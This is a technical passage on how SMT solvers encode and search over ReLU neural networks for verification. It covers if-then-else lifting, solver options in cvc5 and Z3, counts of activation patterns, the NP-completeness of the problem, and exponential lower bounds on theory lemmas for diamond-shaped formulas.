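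Lahiri (2003) replied in *if-then-else in SMT-LIB* with experience from UCLID, a verifier that translated formulas for SAT solvers. Replacing conditionals with auxiliary variables had slowed solving by orders of magnitude, and UCLID did much better when it multiplied the conditionals out. The message gives no timings. Multiplying out could in principle produce an exponentially large formula, but this was rare on the team's benchmarks, and storing each repeated subexpression only once kept the formulas small. Lahiri also pointed out that auxiliary variables interfere with "positive equality", a shortcut for formulas about unspecified functions that lets a prover assume certain terms have different values.

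SMT-LIB adopted the number-valued conditional, and the queries in the previous section use it. But neither message is a strong argument against fresh variables for ReLU networks. The equation for each ReLU is a top-level constraint from the start, and the final scores normally depend on all of them, so there is rarely a p that would make a guard irrelevant. Network queries also contain no unspecified functions. Sharing would not help with multiplying out, because it works only when the copies are identical, and the eight atoms in the table are all different inequalities.

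### Conversion with cofactors

In 2009, Hyondeuk Kim, Fabio Somenzi and HoonSang Jin published a more careful form of lifting that simplifies the formula after every step. The aim is to remove most of the copies before the next step multiplies them. Kim's thesis describes the method in detail.

The method starts with rewrites that take little computation. A conditional with two identical branches becomes that branch. If a conditional is nested inside another with the same guard, the preprocessor removes the inner one. When a conditional's possible values are all constants, the preprocessor compares them directly. For example, if the values are 201, 202 and 203, an equation with 204 is false.

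It then takes each comparison that still contains a conditional and proceeds as follows:

1. Pick an atom A from one of the guards.
2. Build two versions of the comparison, one with A true and one with A false. These are the cofactors.
3. Use arithmetic to simplify each version. For example, if A is x < 0 and is true, then x < 3 must be true and x > 1 must be false.
4. Join the two versions as ite(A, first version, second version), and repeat the process on any conditionals that remain.

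A slightly simplified version of one of Kim's examples shows how much can vanish. Let A be x ≥ 50, let B be y ≤ 58, and take the comparison

ite(A, 36, ite(B, x, y)) ≤ 55

If A is true, the comparison becomes 36 ≤ 55, which is true. If A is false, x is below 50 and the comparison becomes ite(B, x, y) ≤ 55. If B is then true, this is x ≤ 55, which follows from x < 50. If B is false, it is y ≤ 55, which contradicts y > 58. The comparison therefore simplifies to "A or B", with no conditional and no new arithmetic atom.

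Kim built the method into a solver called Sateen and tested it on the linear integer arithmetic problems from the annual SMT competition, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. More than 90% of these problems came from two families full of conditionals, one of them generated by a bounded model checker for software. Sateen was often ten times faster than the 2008 competition version of Z3 and often a few orders of magnitude faster than MathSAT and Yices. The other solvers also benefited from the simplification. Each solved every simplified bounded-model-checking problem in less than a second, not counting the preprocessing. The quick rewrites alone did not achieve this. On ten randomly selected problems, they removed about 15% of the conditionals, and in the largest of the ten, the count fell from 72,892 to 62,457.

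These impressive results probably do not carry over to ReLU networks, because the method relies on one atom deciding another. Over the reals, one linear inequality implies another only if their boundaries are parallel (leaving aside inequalities that are always true or always false). Two neurons in the same layer almost never have parallel boundaries, so fixing the phase of one cannot decide the phase of the other unless the solver also considers the input box and the other constraints. In the three-ReLU table, the simplifications would remove the constant case 0 > 5 and the case −u₂ > 5, which contradicts u₂ ≥ 0. Six of the eight atoms would remain, and with 50 ReLUs the formula would still be far too large. Kim acknowledges that the method can blow up when there is little to simplify, and was working on combining it with fresh variables.

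### Current settings in cvc5 and Z3

Both solvers still contain descendants of these methods, mostly as options. The main ones, from cvc5's *Options* page and Microsoft's documentation, are:

| Solver | Option or tactic | Effect | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 | `ite-simp` | Simplifies conditionals with Kim's method | Off by default |
| cvc5 | `simp-ite-compress` | Compresses the result afterwards | Off by default |
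| cvc5 | `early-ite-removal` | Removes conditionals earlier in preprocessing | Off by default |
| cvc5 | `arith-static-learning` | Derives facts about conditionals from bounds | On by default |
| Z3 | `elim-term-ite` | Introduces fresh variables | User can request it |
| Z3 | `blast-term-ite` | Lifts conditionals | User can request it |
| Z3 | `cofactor-term-ite` | Lifts conditionals using cofactors | User can request it |

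A tactic in Z3 is a named transformation that users can combine with others. Microsoft describes the tactic `blast-term-ite` as expensive and recommends `elim-term-ite` where possible. One exception is difference logic, a restricted form of arithmetic in which every atom compares the difference of two variables with a constant. Faster algorithms exist for this form, but `elim-term-ite` can take a formula outside it. For example, replacing the if-then-else term in x + ite(g, 1, 2) ≤ y with a fresh variable z gives x + z ≤ y, which has three variables. Lifting the term with `blast-term-ite` instead gives two atoms that fit the form, x − y ≤ −1 and x − y ≤ −2. The weighted sums of a neural network do not fit even after lifting, so this reason for lifting does not apply to them. Users who still lift can limit how much the formula grows, but there is no limit by default.

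The compression step in cvc5 is a compromise between the two methods. After lifting, the solver finds Boolean subformulas that appear in more than one place and gives each a fresh *Boolean* variable (source code by King, Niemetz and Barrett, 2021). This keeps the simplifications that lifting made possible and avoids processing the same subformula repeatedly. The file credits Kim, Somenzi and Jin, along with earlier work by Jerry Burch on verifying microprocessors.

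For ReLUs, `arith-static-learning` may be the most relevant entry in the table, because it adds bounds that the two ReLU clauses lack. If the solver has the bound z ≥ 0 from the start, it can reject a negative output without trying either phase.

In March 2025, *turn on ite simplification by default* (Bjorner, 2025) changed Z3's Boolean rewriter to simplify conditionals without a special setting. In February 2026, Z3's developers replaced the code behind both lifting tactics. Local rewrites like these can shorten a formula, but they cannot simplify a ReLU whose phase is open, because its two branches differ and neither settles the guard.

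### Bit-vectors and multiplexers

The conditional is handled differently when fixed-point numbers are encoded as bit-vectors. cvc5 solves bit-vector problems mainly by bit-blasting, which represents each bit of a number as a Boolean variable and translates the arithmetic into a Boolean circuit and then into clauses. The SAT solver handles these clauses without simplex.

In such a circuit, an ite is a row of multiplexers. A multiplexer is a switch with two data inputs and a control input that selects one of them. If s, t and y are w bits wide, the translation of y = ite(g, s, t) has one multiplexer for each bit i:

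yᵢ = (g ∧ sᵢ) ∨ (¬g ∧ tᵢ)

All w multiplexers share the control input g. A ReLU needs no comparison circuit to compute it, because signed integers normally use two's complement, in which the top bit is 1 for negative numbers and 0 for all others. Call this sign bit n. One branch of a ReLU is zero, so each multiplexer shrinks to a single gate:

yᵢ = ¬n ∧ uᵢ

Take ten-bit numbers with six fractional bits. The value 3/64 is 0000000011. Its sign bit is 0, so the gates copy every bit to the output. The value −3/64 is 1111111101. Its sign bit is 1, and all the gates return 0. The output's own sign bit is always 0, which leaves nine gates, and each gate takes three clauses:

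- ¬yᵢ ∨ ¬n
- ¬yᵢ ∨ uᵢ
- yᵢ ∨ n ∨ ¬uᵢ

A ten-bit ReLU therefore needs 27 clauses and a 32-bit one needs 93. At 32 bits, 300 ReLUs need 27,900 clauses, which is a small number for a modern SAT solver. The multipliers in the weighted sums take up far more of the circuit.

The guard has to use a signed comparison. SMT-LIB has separate signed and unsigned comparison operators for bit-vectors, and an unsigned number is always at least zero. With the unsigned operator, the ReLU would always return its input, and the solver would verify a different network without any warning.

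The circuit also lets the SAT solver make some deductions that need arithmetic in the real-valued encoding. As soon as the SAT solver sets any output bit to 1, the first clause forces n to 0, so the ReLU is active. Over the reals, the solver can infer u ≥ 0 from z > 0 only after the theory solver has ruled out z = 0. But when all the output bits are 0 or undecided, the circuit doesn't determine the phase either, and the SAT solver has to try values for n as it would for any other guard.

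cvc5 handles floating-point formulas similarly, first translating them into bit-vectors. The sign bit alone is not quite enough to tell whether a floating-point value is negative, because NaN and negative zero can also have a sign bit of 1.

### Formula size and search size

Fresh variables and multiplexers both keep the formula compact by encoding each ReLU once and leaving its phase undecided. The clause count therefore does not show how many phase combinations the solver may have to rule out.

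Two queries about the same network can have formulas of the same length but need very different amounts of search. If the input box is so small that every ReLU has only one possible phase, then only one activation pattern is feasible, every wrong guess contradicts the bounds, and the search can be short. Widening the box changes only the numbers in the input constraints, but many ReLUs may then have two possible phases, and the solver may have to examine their combinations. Full lifting would write those combinations out in the formula, so their number would be obvious before solving starts, whereas the compact encodings leave them to the search.

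## How many branches a network produces

A network with N ReLUs gives a formula with N guards. Each guard can be true or false, so there are 2^N combinations. For an ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these combinations never occur, because no allowed input produces them. The ones that can occur are called feasible activation patterns, and there can be far fewer of them than 2^N.

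A counterexample can only lie in a feasible activation pattern, but the formula doesn't mark which patterns are infeasible, so the solver has to rule those out.

Most of what is known about the number of feasible patterns comes from research on linear regions, the pieces of the input space on which a network computes a single affine function. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions of the term in use, which give different counts. One of its examples is a network with six ReLUs that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). The ReLUs have 64 combinations of phases, of which seven are feasible if a ReLU with input zero counts as inactive. Two of those seven occur only on the line y = 0. The network computes three different affine functions.

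A solver that fixes phases treats two activation patterns as separate cases even if they lead to the same function, so the number of patterns matters more to it than the number of linear regions. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions (the sets of inputs that share a pattern), and that the two numbers are very similar for almost all choices of weights.

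### One layer

In the first layer, the inputs at which a ReLU changes phase satisfy w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b = 0. With two inputs this is a line, with three a plane, and in general a hyperplane. These hyperplanes cut the input space into regions, and each region corresponds to one feasible pattern.

Three ReLUs with inputs x, y and x + y − 1 have eight combinations of active and inactive states, but the lines where their inputs equal zero divide the plane into only seven regions. The missing combination would require x and y to be negative and x + y to be at least 1, which is impossible.

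To count regions in general, let R(N, d) be the largest number that N hyperplanes can produce in d dimensions. A new hyperplane cuts in two every region that it passes through. The N − 1 older hyperplanes divide the new one into at most R(N − 1, d − 1) parts, and each part lies in a different region. Therefore

R(N, d) = R(N − 1, d) + R(N − 1, d − 1)

and repeated use of this rule gives

R(N, d) = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

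where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of N. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the formula to Thomas Zaslavsky's work of 1975. Hyperplanes in random positions reach this maximum.

The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 ReLUs and five inputs, so at most 2,369,936 of its 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) activation patterns are feasible, or about one in 475 million. The bound is this low because the layer has few inputs. For a layer with N ReLUs and at least N inputs, the bound is 2^N. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so a first layer of 50 ReLUs could produce all 2⁵⁰ patterns.

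### Deeper networks

Within one region of the first layer, the inputs to the second layer are affine functions of x, so the boundary of a second-layer ReLU is straight inside each region but can bend where it crosses into the next. The 50 ReLUs of the second layer can divide each region into at most 2,369,936 parts, and each later layer can divide those parts again in the same way. Six layers therefore produce at most 2,369,936⁶, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸, regions.

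Serra and colleagues attribute this product bound to Guido Montúfar and improve on it. An inactive ReLU outputs zero, so if only j ReLUs in a layer are active, the layer's output varies in at most j dimensions, and later layers cannot divide it into as many parts. The improvement matters for networks with narrow layers, especially near the input, but it does not change the bound for ACAS Xu, where every layer is ten times as wide as the input.

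Some networks come fairly close to the upper bound. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain how depth can multiply patterns by folding the input space. A simple version uses one input between 0 and 1 and two ReLUs per layer:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

This function rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second, so it maps each half onto the whole interval. The next layer's function is therefore repeated in each half, and after L layers the composed function has 2^L straight pieces. The first ReLU in each layer is always active. The other L ReLUs, one per layer, go through all 2^L combinations of active and inactive as the single input variable ranges over the interval.

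The construction of Montúfar and colleagues, as improved by Serra and colleagues, uses the same idea in five dimensions to give a network of the same shape as ACAS Xu with at least 2.6 × 10³² regions. Its weights are chosen specifically to produce many regions, however, and trained networks look quite different.

Hanin and Rolnick studied the average over random weights instead of the maximum. Under conditions that limit how steep the neurons are and how concentrated the biases are, they proved that the expected number of activation regions in a cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

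(TN)^d / d!

for a constant T, provided that the cube is not too small and N ≥ d. Depth does not appear in the formula. To create many patterns, a neuron's input has to cross zero again and again as x varies. That takes either very steep functions or carefully coordinated weights, and random initialisation is unlikely to produce them. For the whole input space they estimate at most N^d/d! patterns on average, but this is a heuristic and not a theorem. With N = 300 and d = 5, it gives about 2 × 10¹⁰.

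Training could in principle change the number of regions, so Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The count started at about N²/2, matching the estimate for two dimensions, and changed little during training.

The estimate also works fairly well for ACAS Xu. In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) computed the exact linear pieces of one of these networks on eight two-dimensional slices, in which only the intruder's position varied. Each slice had between 30,769 and 38,965 pieces, compared with an estimate of 300²/2 = 45,000.

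| Count for an ACAS Xu network | Size |
|---|---|
| Guards | 300 |
| Combinations of guards | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Upper bound on feasible patterns for this shape | 1.8 × 10³⁸ |
| Regions in a specially built network of this shape | at least 2.6 × 10³² |
| Estimate for typical weights | 2 × 10¹⁰ |

Even 2 × 10¹⁰ patterns are too many to check one by one. At a thousand per second it would take nearly eight months.

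A verifier has no known efficient way to compute the exact number of linear regions in advance. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting them is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a Boolean formula. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard.

### Unstable ReLUs and the input region

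The bounds so far cover the whole input space, but a query is about a region H. Many ReLUs are stable there, meaning their phase is the same for every input in H, and a verifier can often identify them beforehand by computing bounds on their inputs. Only the unstable ones need a case split. If k ReLUs are unstable, there are at most 2^k cases, a bound that *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) uses to measure the work a split involves. With 20 unstable ReLUs, the maximum is about a million cases, regardless of the network's size.

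For a first-layer neuron, a short calculation shows when it becomes unstable. Let H be a box of radius ε around c, and let u(c) be the neuron's weighted sum at the centre. Over the box, the sum ranges over

u(c) ± ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

so the ReLU is unstable if this range extends to both sides of zero. In the two-ReLU network with centre (0.75, 0.5), the sum 2x₁ − 3x₂ is zero at the centre, so the first ReLU is unstable for every positive ε. The other sum, x₁ + 4x₂, is 2.75 at the centre and varies by 5ε either way. Its ReLU is stable up to ε = 0.55 and unstable beyond that.

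At ε = 0.6 both ReLUs are unstable, but only three of the four patterns are feasible, because the two ReLUs cannot both be inactive. In that box x₁ is at least 0.15. If the first ReLU is inactive, then 3x₂ > 2x₁, so x₂ is positive. Then x₁ + 4x₂ is also positive, and the second ReLU is active. So 2^k, like 2^N, is only an upper bound on the number of feasible patterns.

As the box grows, more first-layer ReLUs become unstable and their outputs vary more, which widens the ranges of the sums in the second layer, and so on through later layers. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) calls the number of regions near a given input the local number, as opposed to the global one. Hanin and Rolnick's bound is proportional to the volume of the cube, so with five inputs, doubling the cube's width multiplies the bound by 32.

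At the other extreme, Katz and colleagues describe earlier work that considered only regions small enough for every ReLU to be stable. Queries over such regions are easy, but the result covers only part of the region the property concerns.

### Unrolled controllers

The number of guards also grows when a network controls a system over time. For example, a network might take the angle and speed of an inverted pendulum as input and output the acceleration that a motor applies. The pendulum then moves to a new state, which becomes the network's next input. To check T steps, a bounded model checker unrolls this loop, which puts T copies of the network into the formula. For a controller with 100 ReLUs, ten steps produce 1,000 guards and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) combinations of branches.

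The copies have the same weights but receive different inputs, so a ReLU can be active at one step and inactive at the next. The only free inputs are the very few in the initial state. If the next state is an affine function of the current state and the network's output, the unrolled system is in effect one network, T times as deep. The folding example shows that a deep network can have many activation patterns even with few inputs.

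Sotoudeh and Thakur tested how far verification could get on three such controllers, each with a two-dimensional state. They replaced the controllers' tanh functions with hard tanh. They compared Reluplex with their own method, which computes the exact set of states reachable after each step. Within an hour, the two methods completed the following numbers of steps:

| Controller | Reluplex | Reachable sets |
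|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 51 (counterexample) |
| Quadcopter | 6 | 25 |
| Satellite | 4 | 13 |

Reluplex needed a separate query for each number of steps and repeated its work on earlier steps, whereas the other method started each step from the set it had already computed. That other method relies on the state having only two dimensions, because it lists the network's linear pieces explicitly. The experiment did not include an if-then-else encoding, but a general-purpose solver given T copies of the network would face the same growth in guards.

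The pendulum first reached an unsafe state at step 51, so a bounded check of 50 steps would have missed the violation. To prove safety for any number of steps, it is enough to find a set of safe states that contains all the initial states and that the system cannot leave in one step. This requires only one copy of the network.

### SAT formulas as ReLU networks

The folding network's many patterns do not by themselves make it hard to verify, because a cleverer method might not need to check each one. A reduction from SAT gives stronger evidence of hardness. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for a Boolean formula's variables makes the formula true. It is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists (the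 conjecture P ≠ NP). If every SAT formula can be turned into a ReLU query of similar size, then verifying ReLU networks is at least as hard as SAT.

Manino and colleagues give the four building blocks, or gadgets. They represent false as 0 and true as 1:

| Gadget | Formula |
|---|---|
| Negation of x | y = 1 − x |
| Disjunction ("or") of x₁, …, xₙ | y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − … − xₙ) |
| Conjunction ("and") of x₁, …, xₙ | y = ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − n + 1) |
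| Binarisation of x | x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 |

The disjunction needs its ReLU to keep the output at exactly 1 when several inputs are 1. Binarisation is the condition x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which forces x to be 0 or 1. It is needed because a network's inputs are real numbers, and a box can restrict x only to the interval from 0 to 1. If x is below ½, the ReLU returns zero and the condition becomes x = 0. Otherwise it becomes x − (2x − 1) = 0, so x = 1.

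Take the formula (p or q) and (not p or not q), which is true when exactly one of p and q is true. Let x₁ stand for p and x₂ for q. One ReLU per clause detects whether that clause is false:

c₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

c₂ = ReLU(1 − (1 − x₁) − (1 − x₂)) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network has two outputs:

y₁ = 1 − c₁ − c₂

y₂ = x₁ − ReLU(2x₁ − 1) + x₂ − ReLU(2x₂ − 1)

The query is for an input with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 such that y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0. Neither of the two terms in y₂ can be negative in this range, so y₂ is zero only if each input is 0 or 1. The conjunction gadget's own ReLU is unnecessary because the query requires y₁ to be exactly 1.

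| x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ | Satisfies the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | no |

The last row shows why binarisation is necessary. At (½, ½) neither clause ReLU detects a problem, and only y₂ rules the point out.

A formula with n variables and m clauses needs m ReLUs for the clauses and n for binarisation, all in one hidden layer. Manino and colleagues use another n ReLUs, which are always active, to pass the inputs through the layer. The ReLU in each binarisation gadget is active if its variable is true and inactive if it is false. Choosing the phases of these n ReLUs therefore means choosing truth values, and all 2ⁿ choices are feasible in the box. Manino and colleagues generated 96 test networks with known answers in this way.

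### A correction to the original proof

Katz and colleagues had used a similar reduction in the Reluplex paper, but with a different binarisation gadget. For a small ε, they required

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

and claimed that for x between 0 and 1 this forces x to be within ε of 0 or 1. In fact, as Manino and colleagues point out, every x in the interval satisfies it. At x = ½ with ε = 0.1, for example, both ReLUs return zero.

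The error makes the reduction incorrect. Adding the clauses (p or not q) and (not p or q) to the example makes the formula unsatisfiable. At (½, ½), the two literals in each clause add up to 1, so none of the four clause ReLUs detects a violation. With the original gadget, the network query would therefore be satisfiable even though the formula is not.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, had already found this flaw and repaired it with another gadget. They also found a gap in the other half of the proof, which must show that a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but did not show that an input with a manageable number of digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phase of every ReLU, which leaves a linear program. A computer can solve linear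 programs in polynomial time, and their solutions have manageable length. The theorem therefore stands, and verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

### What the theorem rules out

A solver that could decide every ReLU query in polynomial time could also decide SAT in polynomial time. So unless P = NP, no encoding makes every query solvable in polynomial time, whether it uses if-then-else terms, an "or" for each ReLU, or integer variables. Showing that the worst case takes exponential time requires a stronger conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis. The choice of encoding can still make a large difference on particular networks, and trained networks need not resemble SAT formulas.

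Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard even for simple networks, such as those with one hidden layer and one output, or those whose weights and biases all come from a set of three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. The problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because there are then only a fixed number of activation patterns to try.

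Verification is also easier when the number of inputs is fixed. The SAT construction needs one input per variable. With d inputs, a single layer of N ReLUs has at most R(N, d) patterns, which for fixed d grows roughly like N^d, so a solver could list them all in polynomial time. However, the exponent rises with every added input, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives evidence that this is unavoidable. It reduces the problem of finding k mutually connected points in a graph to a question about two-layer networks whose number of inputs is proportional to k. No known algorithm for the graph problem has an exponent that stays fixed as k grows.

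## Why undecided branches are expensive

A single theory lemma can exclude many activation patterns, so the solver does not always have to check them one at a time. A lemma that involves k guards excludes one in every 2^k combinations. In an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 guards, a lemma about three of them removes an eighth of all combinations, while a lemma about all 300 removes only one. The search time therefore depends on how many guards the solver has to decide before the arithmetic becomes contradictory, and with the conditional encoding it often has to decide nearly all of them.

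### Open guards and free outputs

Undecided branches slow verification because the two clauses that link a ReLU's input u to its output z give the theory solver z = u or z = 0 only after the SAT engine decides the guard. Until then, the theory solver has an equation for u and equations that use z, but nothing connecting u to z.

In the earlier two-ReLU network, with the box of radius 0.01 and the query z₁ + z₂ < 2.7, simplex can initially satisfy all its constraints with z₁ = −1000, a value that no ReLU can return. The second guard is true throughout the box because u₂ is at least 2.70 there. A solver that derives this bound can set the guard to true without guessing, a step called theory propagation, and then z₂ = u₂ follows. But z₁ is still free, so no contradiction appears until the SAT engine decides the first guard, and it has to try both values.

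The solver would have avoided the split if it had one more fact, z₁ ≥ 0. Then z₁ + z₂ would be at least 2.70, and the query would fail immediately in either phase of the first ReLU.

### A sum of absolute values

With one open guard the delay costs two lemmas. The following artificial network illustrates how bad it can get. It has n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs per input:

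pᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) and qᵢ = ReLU(−xᵢ)

The network's output y is the sum of all the pᵢ and qᵢ. For each input, one of the two ReLUs returns the absolute value of xᵢ and the other returns zero, so y = |x₁| + … + |xₙ|, which is at most n. The solver must determine whether y ≥ n + 0.5 is possible, and a person can see immediately from this bound that it is not.

For a solver, each input has two relevant cases:

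| Sign of xᵢ | Equation for pᵢ | Equation for qᵢ | Largest pᵢ + qᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | pᵢ = xᵢ | qᵢ = 0 | 1 |
| negative | pᵢ = 0 | qᵢ = −xᵢ | 1 |

Let n = 2, so that the query is y ≥ 2.5, and suppose the SAT engine makes both inputs positive. The theory solver then derives y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, which contradicts the query. It looks for a smaller contradictory set of constraints, which would give a lemma that rules out more cases, but none exists. Without p₂ = x₂, for example, nothing limits p₂, so p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 1.5 give y = 2.5. Dropping any of the other three equations also removes the contradiction. The lemma must therefore include all four ReLUs, and it excludes only the case in which both inputs are positive. Each of the other three sign combinations needs its own lemma.

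The argument for general n goes as follows:

1. Each of the 2ⁿ ways to choose the signs corresponds to a truth assignment that satisfies every clause of the formula. It makes the two equations in the matching row of the table true for each input, and the other two false.
2. The solver cannot answer "unsatisfiable" until some theory lemma is false under that assignment. Propositional reasoning alone cannot exclude it, because clauses derived from true clauses are also true.
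3. Such a lemma records a contradiction among constraints that the assignment makes true. The contradiction has to limit every pᵢ and every qᵢ from above, since a single unlimited one could make y as large as required. It therefore contains both equations from the matching row for every input.
4. If any sign changes, those equations are no longer all true, so the lemma does not exclude the new assignment.

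Each lemma thus excludes at most one of the 2ⁿ assignments, so the solver needs at least 2ⁿ lemmas. Some lemmas, such as "xᵢ ≥ 0 or xᵢ ≤ 0", exclude none. This bound holds for any search order, so no heuristic for choosing guards can lower it. With 20 inputs and 40 ReLUs, the solver needs about a million lemmas. With 50 inputs and 100 ReLUs, it would need more than 35,000 years at a thousand lemmas per second.

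Hadarean, Horn and King (2015), in *A Concurrency Problem with Exponential DPLL(T) Proofs*, proved a general lower bound on the number of theory lemmas a proof needs. They call an assignment critical if it satisfies all the clauses and contains exactly one minimal contradiction. If no assignment in a set of critical assignments contains another's contradiction, any proof needs at least as many theory lemmas as the set has members. The 2ⁿ sign choices form such a set. The theorem assumes that lemmas use only atoms from the original formula. Z3 and Yices can add new atoms during the search, so the bound does not strictly apply to them, but they can get by with fewer lemmas only if they add a useful atom.

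### A bound on each ReLU

No ReLU output in this network can exceed 1, so adding the constraints pᵢ ≤ 1 and qᵢ ≤ 1 makes the lemmas shorter. If x₁ is positive, q₁ = 0 is then enough to limit p₁ + q₁ to 1, and the equation p₁ = x₁ can be left out.

But the solver still needs as many lemmas as before, because each lemma must include a condition on every input. If a lemma omits input i, the bounds allow pᵢ = qᵢ = 1, so that input can contribute 2. The other n − 1 inputs can contribute up to 1 each, so the total can reach n + 1, which is more than n + 0.5.

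The bounds do help with easier queries. Suppose the query is y ≥ c, and a lemma fixes the signs of k inputs. Those inputs contribute at most k and the rest at most 2(n − k), which makes 2n − k in total. The lemma is valid only if this is less than c, and it excludes one sign choice in 2^k. For n = 20:

| Query | Inputs each lemma must fix | Lemmas needed (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 40.5 | 0 | 1 |
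| y ≥ 35.5 | 5 | 32 |
| y ≥ 30.5 | 10 | 1,024 |
| y ≥ 25.5 | 15 | 32,768 |
| y ≥ 20.5 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

Without the bounds, every row would need 1,048,576 lemmas, and so would the query y ≥ 1,000,000, even though the true maximum of y is 20. The closer the queried value is to 20, the less the bounds reduce the number of lemmas.

They fall short because they treat the two ReLUs as unrelated. pᵢ reaches 1 only at xᵢ = 1, and qᵢ only at xᵢ = −1, so they cannot both be 1. The solver lacks the inequality pᵢ + qᵢ ≤ 1. If it had this inequality for every i, simplex could add up all n of them and refute the query without deciding any guard. But no atom in the formula expresses the inequality, so a solver that builds lemmas only from existing atoms cannot add it as a lemma. The section on treating ReLU as a constraint explains how a verifier can obtain such inequalities.

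### Diamond formulas

SMT researchers knew about this behaviour long before they verified neural networks. They call the formulas that cause it diamonds because, when a chain of them is drawn as a graph, each "or" splits into two paths that meet again, forming a row of diamonds.

In *How to Compute Worst-Case Execution Time by Optimization Modulo Theory*, Henry, Asavoae and colleagues (2014) ran into the problem of undecided branches when calculating how long a control program can take to run. For example, a program might have n fragments, each with two `if` statements that test the same condition. If the condition is true, the first statement takes 2 units of time and the second takes 3. If it is false, the times are swapped. Each fragment takes 5 units either way, so the program takes 5n. To prove that it never takes longer, a solver has to refute all 2ⁿ combinations of the fragments' conditions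 separately.

As in the sum of absolute values, two conditionals depend on one quantity and cannot both take their largest value. Bounding each separately gives 3 + 3 = 6 units per fragment, and the formula has no atom that limits the sum of the two times to 5. Every solver Henry and colleagues tried took exponential time, and the difficulty rose exponentially as the limit to be proved approached the true maximum, as in the table above.

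Monniaux (2016), in *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, concludes that any pure DPLL(T) solver must take exponential time on diamonds, regardless of its heuristics. The survey gives an example with three stages and times t₀ to t₃. Each stage takes at most 5 units by either of two routes, 2 units and then 3, or 3 and then 2. The query is whether the process can start at t₀ = 0 and finish at t₃ ≥ 16. Both routes through the last stage require t₂ ≥ 11. A solver that can record t₂ ≥ 11 as a new atom can then ignore which route was taken and work backwards to t₁ ≥ 6 and t₀ ≥ 1, which contradicts t₀ = 0. It examines each stage once, so its work grows linearly with the number of stages.

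The model-constructing satisfiability calculus (MCSAT) does this. It assigns values to numerical variables during the search and creates new atoms when it gets stuck. But when Dejan Jovanović ran some of Henry and colleagues' timing formulas in an experimental solver of this type, the solver took unacceptably long.

The solver can also find the missing atom by working out what follows from each branch and keeping what they have in common. Bjørner, de Moura and Dutertre call this a join in *Accelerating lemma learning using joins*. If one branch implies x > 5 and the other implies x > 4, then x > 4 holds in both, and the solver can add it without choosing a branch. The user or developer must decide beforehand what kinds of facts to look for. For the sum of absolute values, joining bounds on single variables gives pᵢ ≤ 1 and qᵢ ≤ 1, which did not help, and joining differences between two variables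 does not help either. The solver has to look for facts about sums, such as pᵢ + qᵢ ≤ 1.

Diamonds are still a problem for solvers that lack such techniques. The coding agent in *LLM2SMT* built a solver for equations between symbols, and the standard benchmarks for that theory include diamonds made of equalities. After its developers described the pattern, the agent wrote a preprocessing step that collects the equalities common to both branches of each "or". With this step, the solver handled these benchmarks instantly. The step collects only equalities, so it could not find the kind of inequality the ReLU example needs.

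Henry and colleagues changed the formula rather than the solver. They calculated an upper limit on the running time of each portion of the program and added these limits as extra constraints, or "cuts". The cuts follow from the original formula, so they do not change the answer. The analysis had timed out on all the largest test programs, but adding the cuts let it finish some of them in less than a minute.

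### Chains that need little search

Many conditionals in a row do not always cause an explosion. As a second illustration, take one input x between −1 and 1 and a chain of 300 ReLUs, in which each passes its output plus 0.5 to the next:

u₁ = x, zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ), uᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + 0.5

The largest possible final output is 1 + 299 × 0.5 = 150.5. The query asks whether z₃₀₀ ≥ 151.

Suppose the SAT engine sets the first guard to true. Then z₁ = x ≥ 0, so u₂ is at least 0.5, which decides the second guard. That gives z₂ = u₂, which decides the third guard, and so on down the chain. At the end, z₃₀₀ = x + 149.5 ≤ 150.5, which contradicts the query. If the engine sets the first guard to false, z₁ is 0 and u₂ is 0.5, which again decides all the other guards. Now z₃₀₀ = 149.5, which also contradicts the query, so the solver needs only two cases to settle a query with 300 guards.

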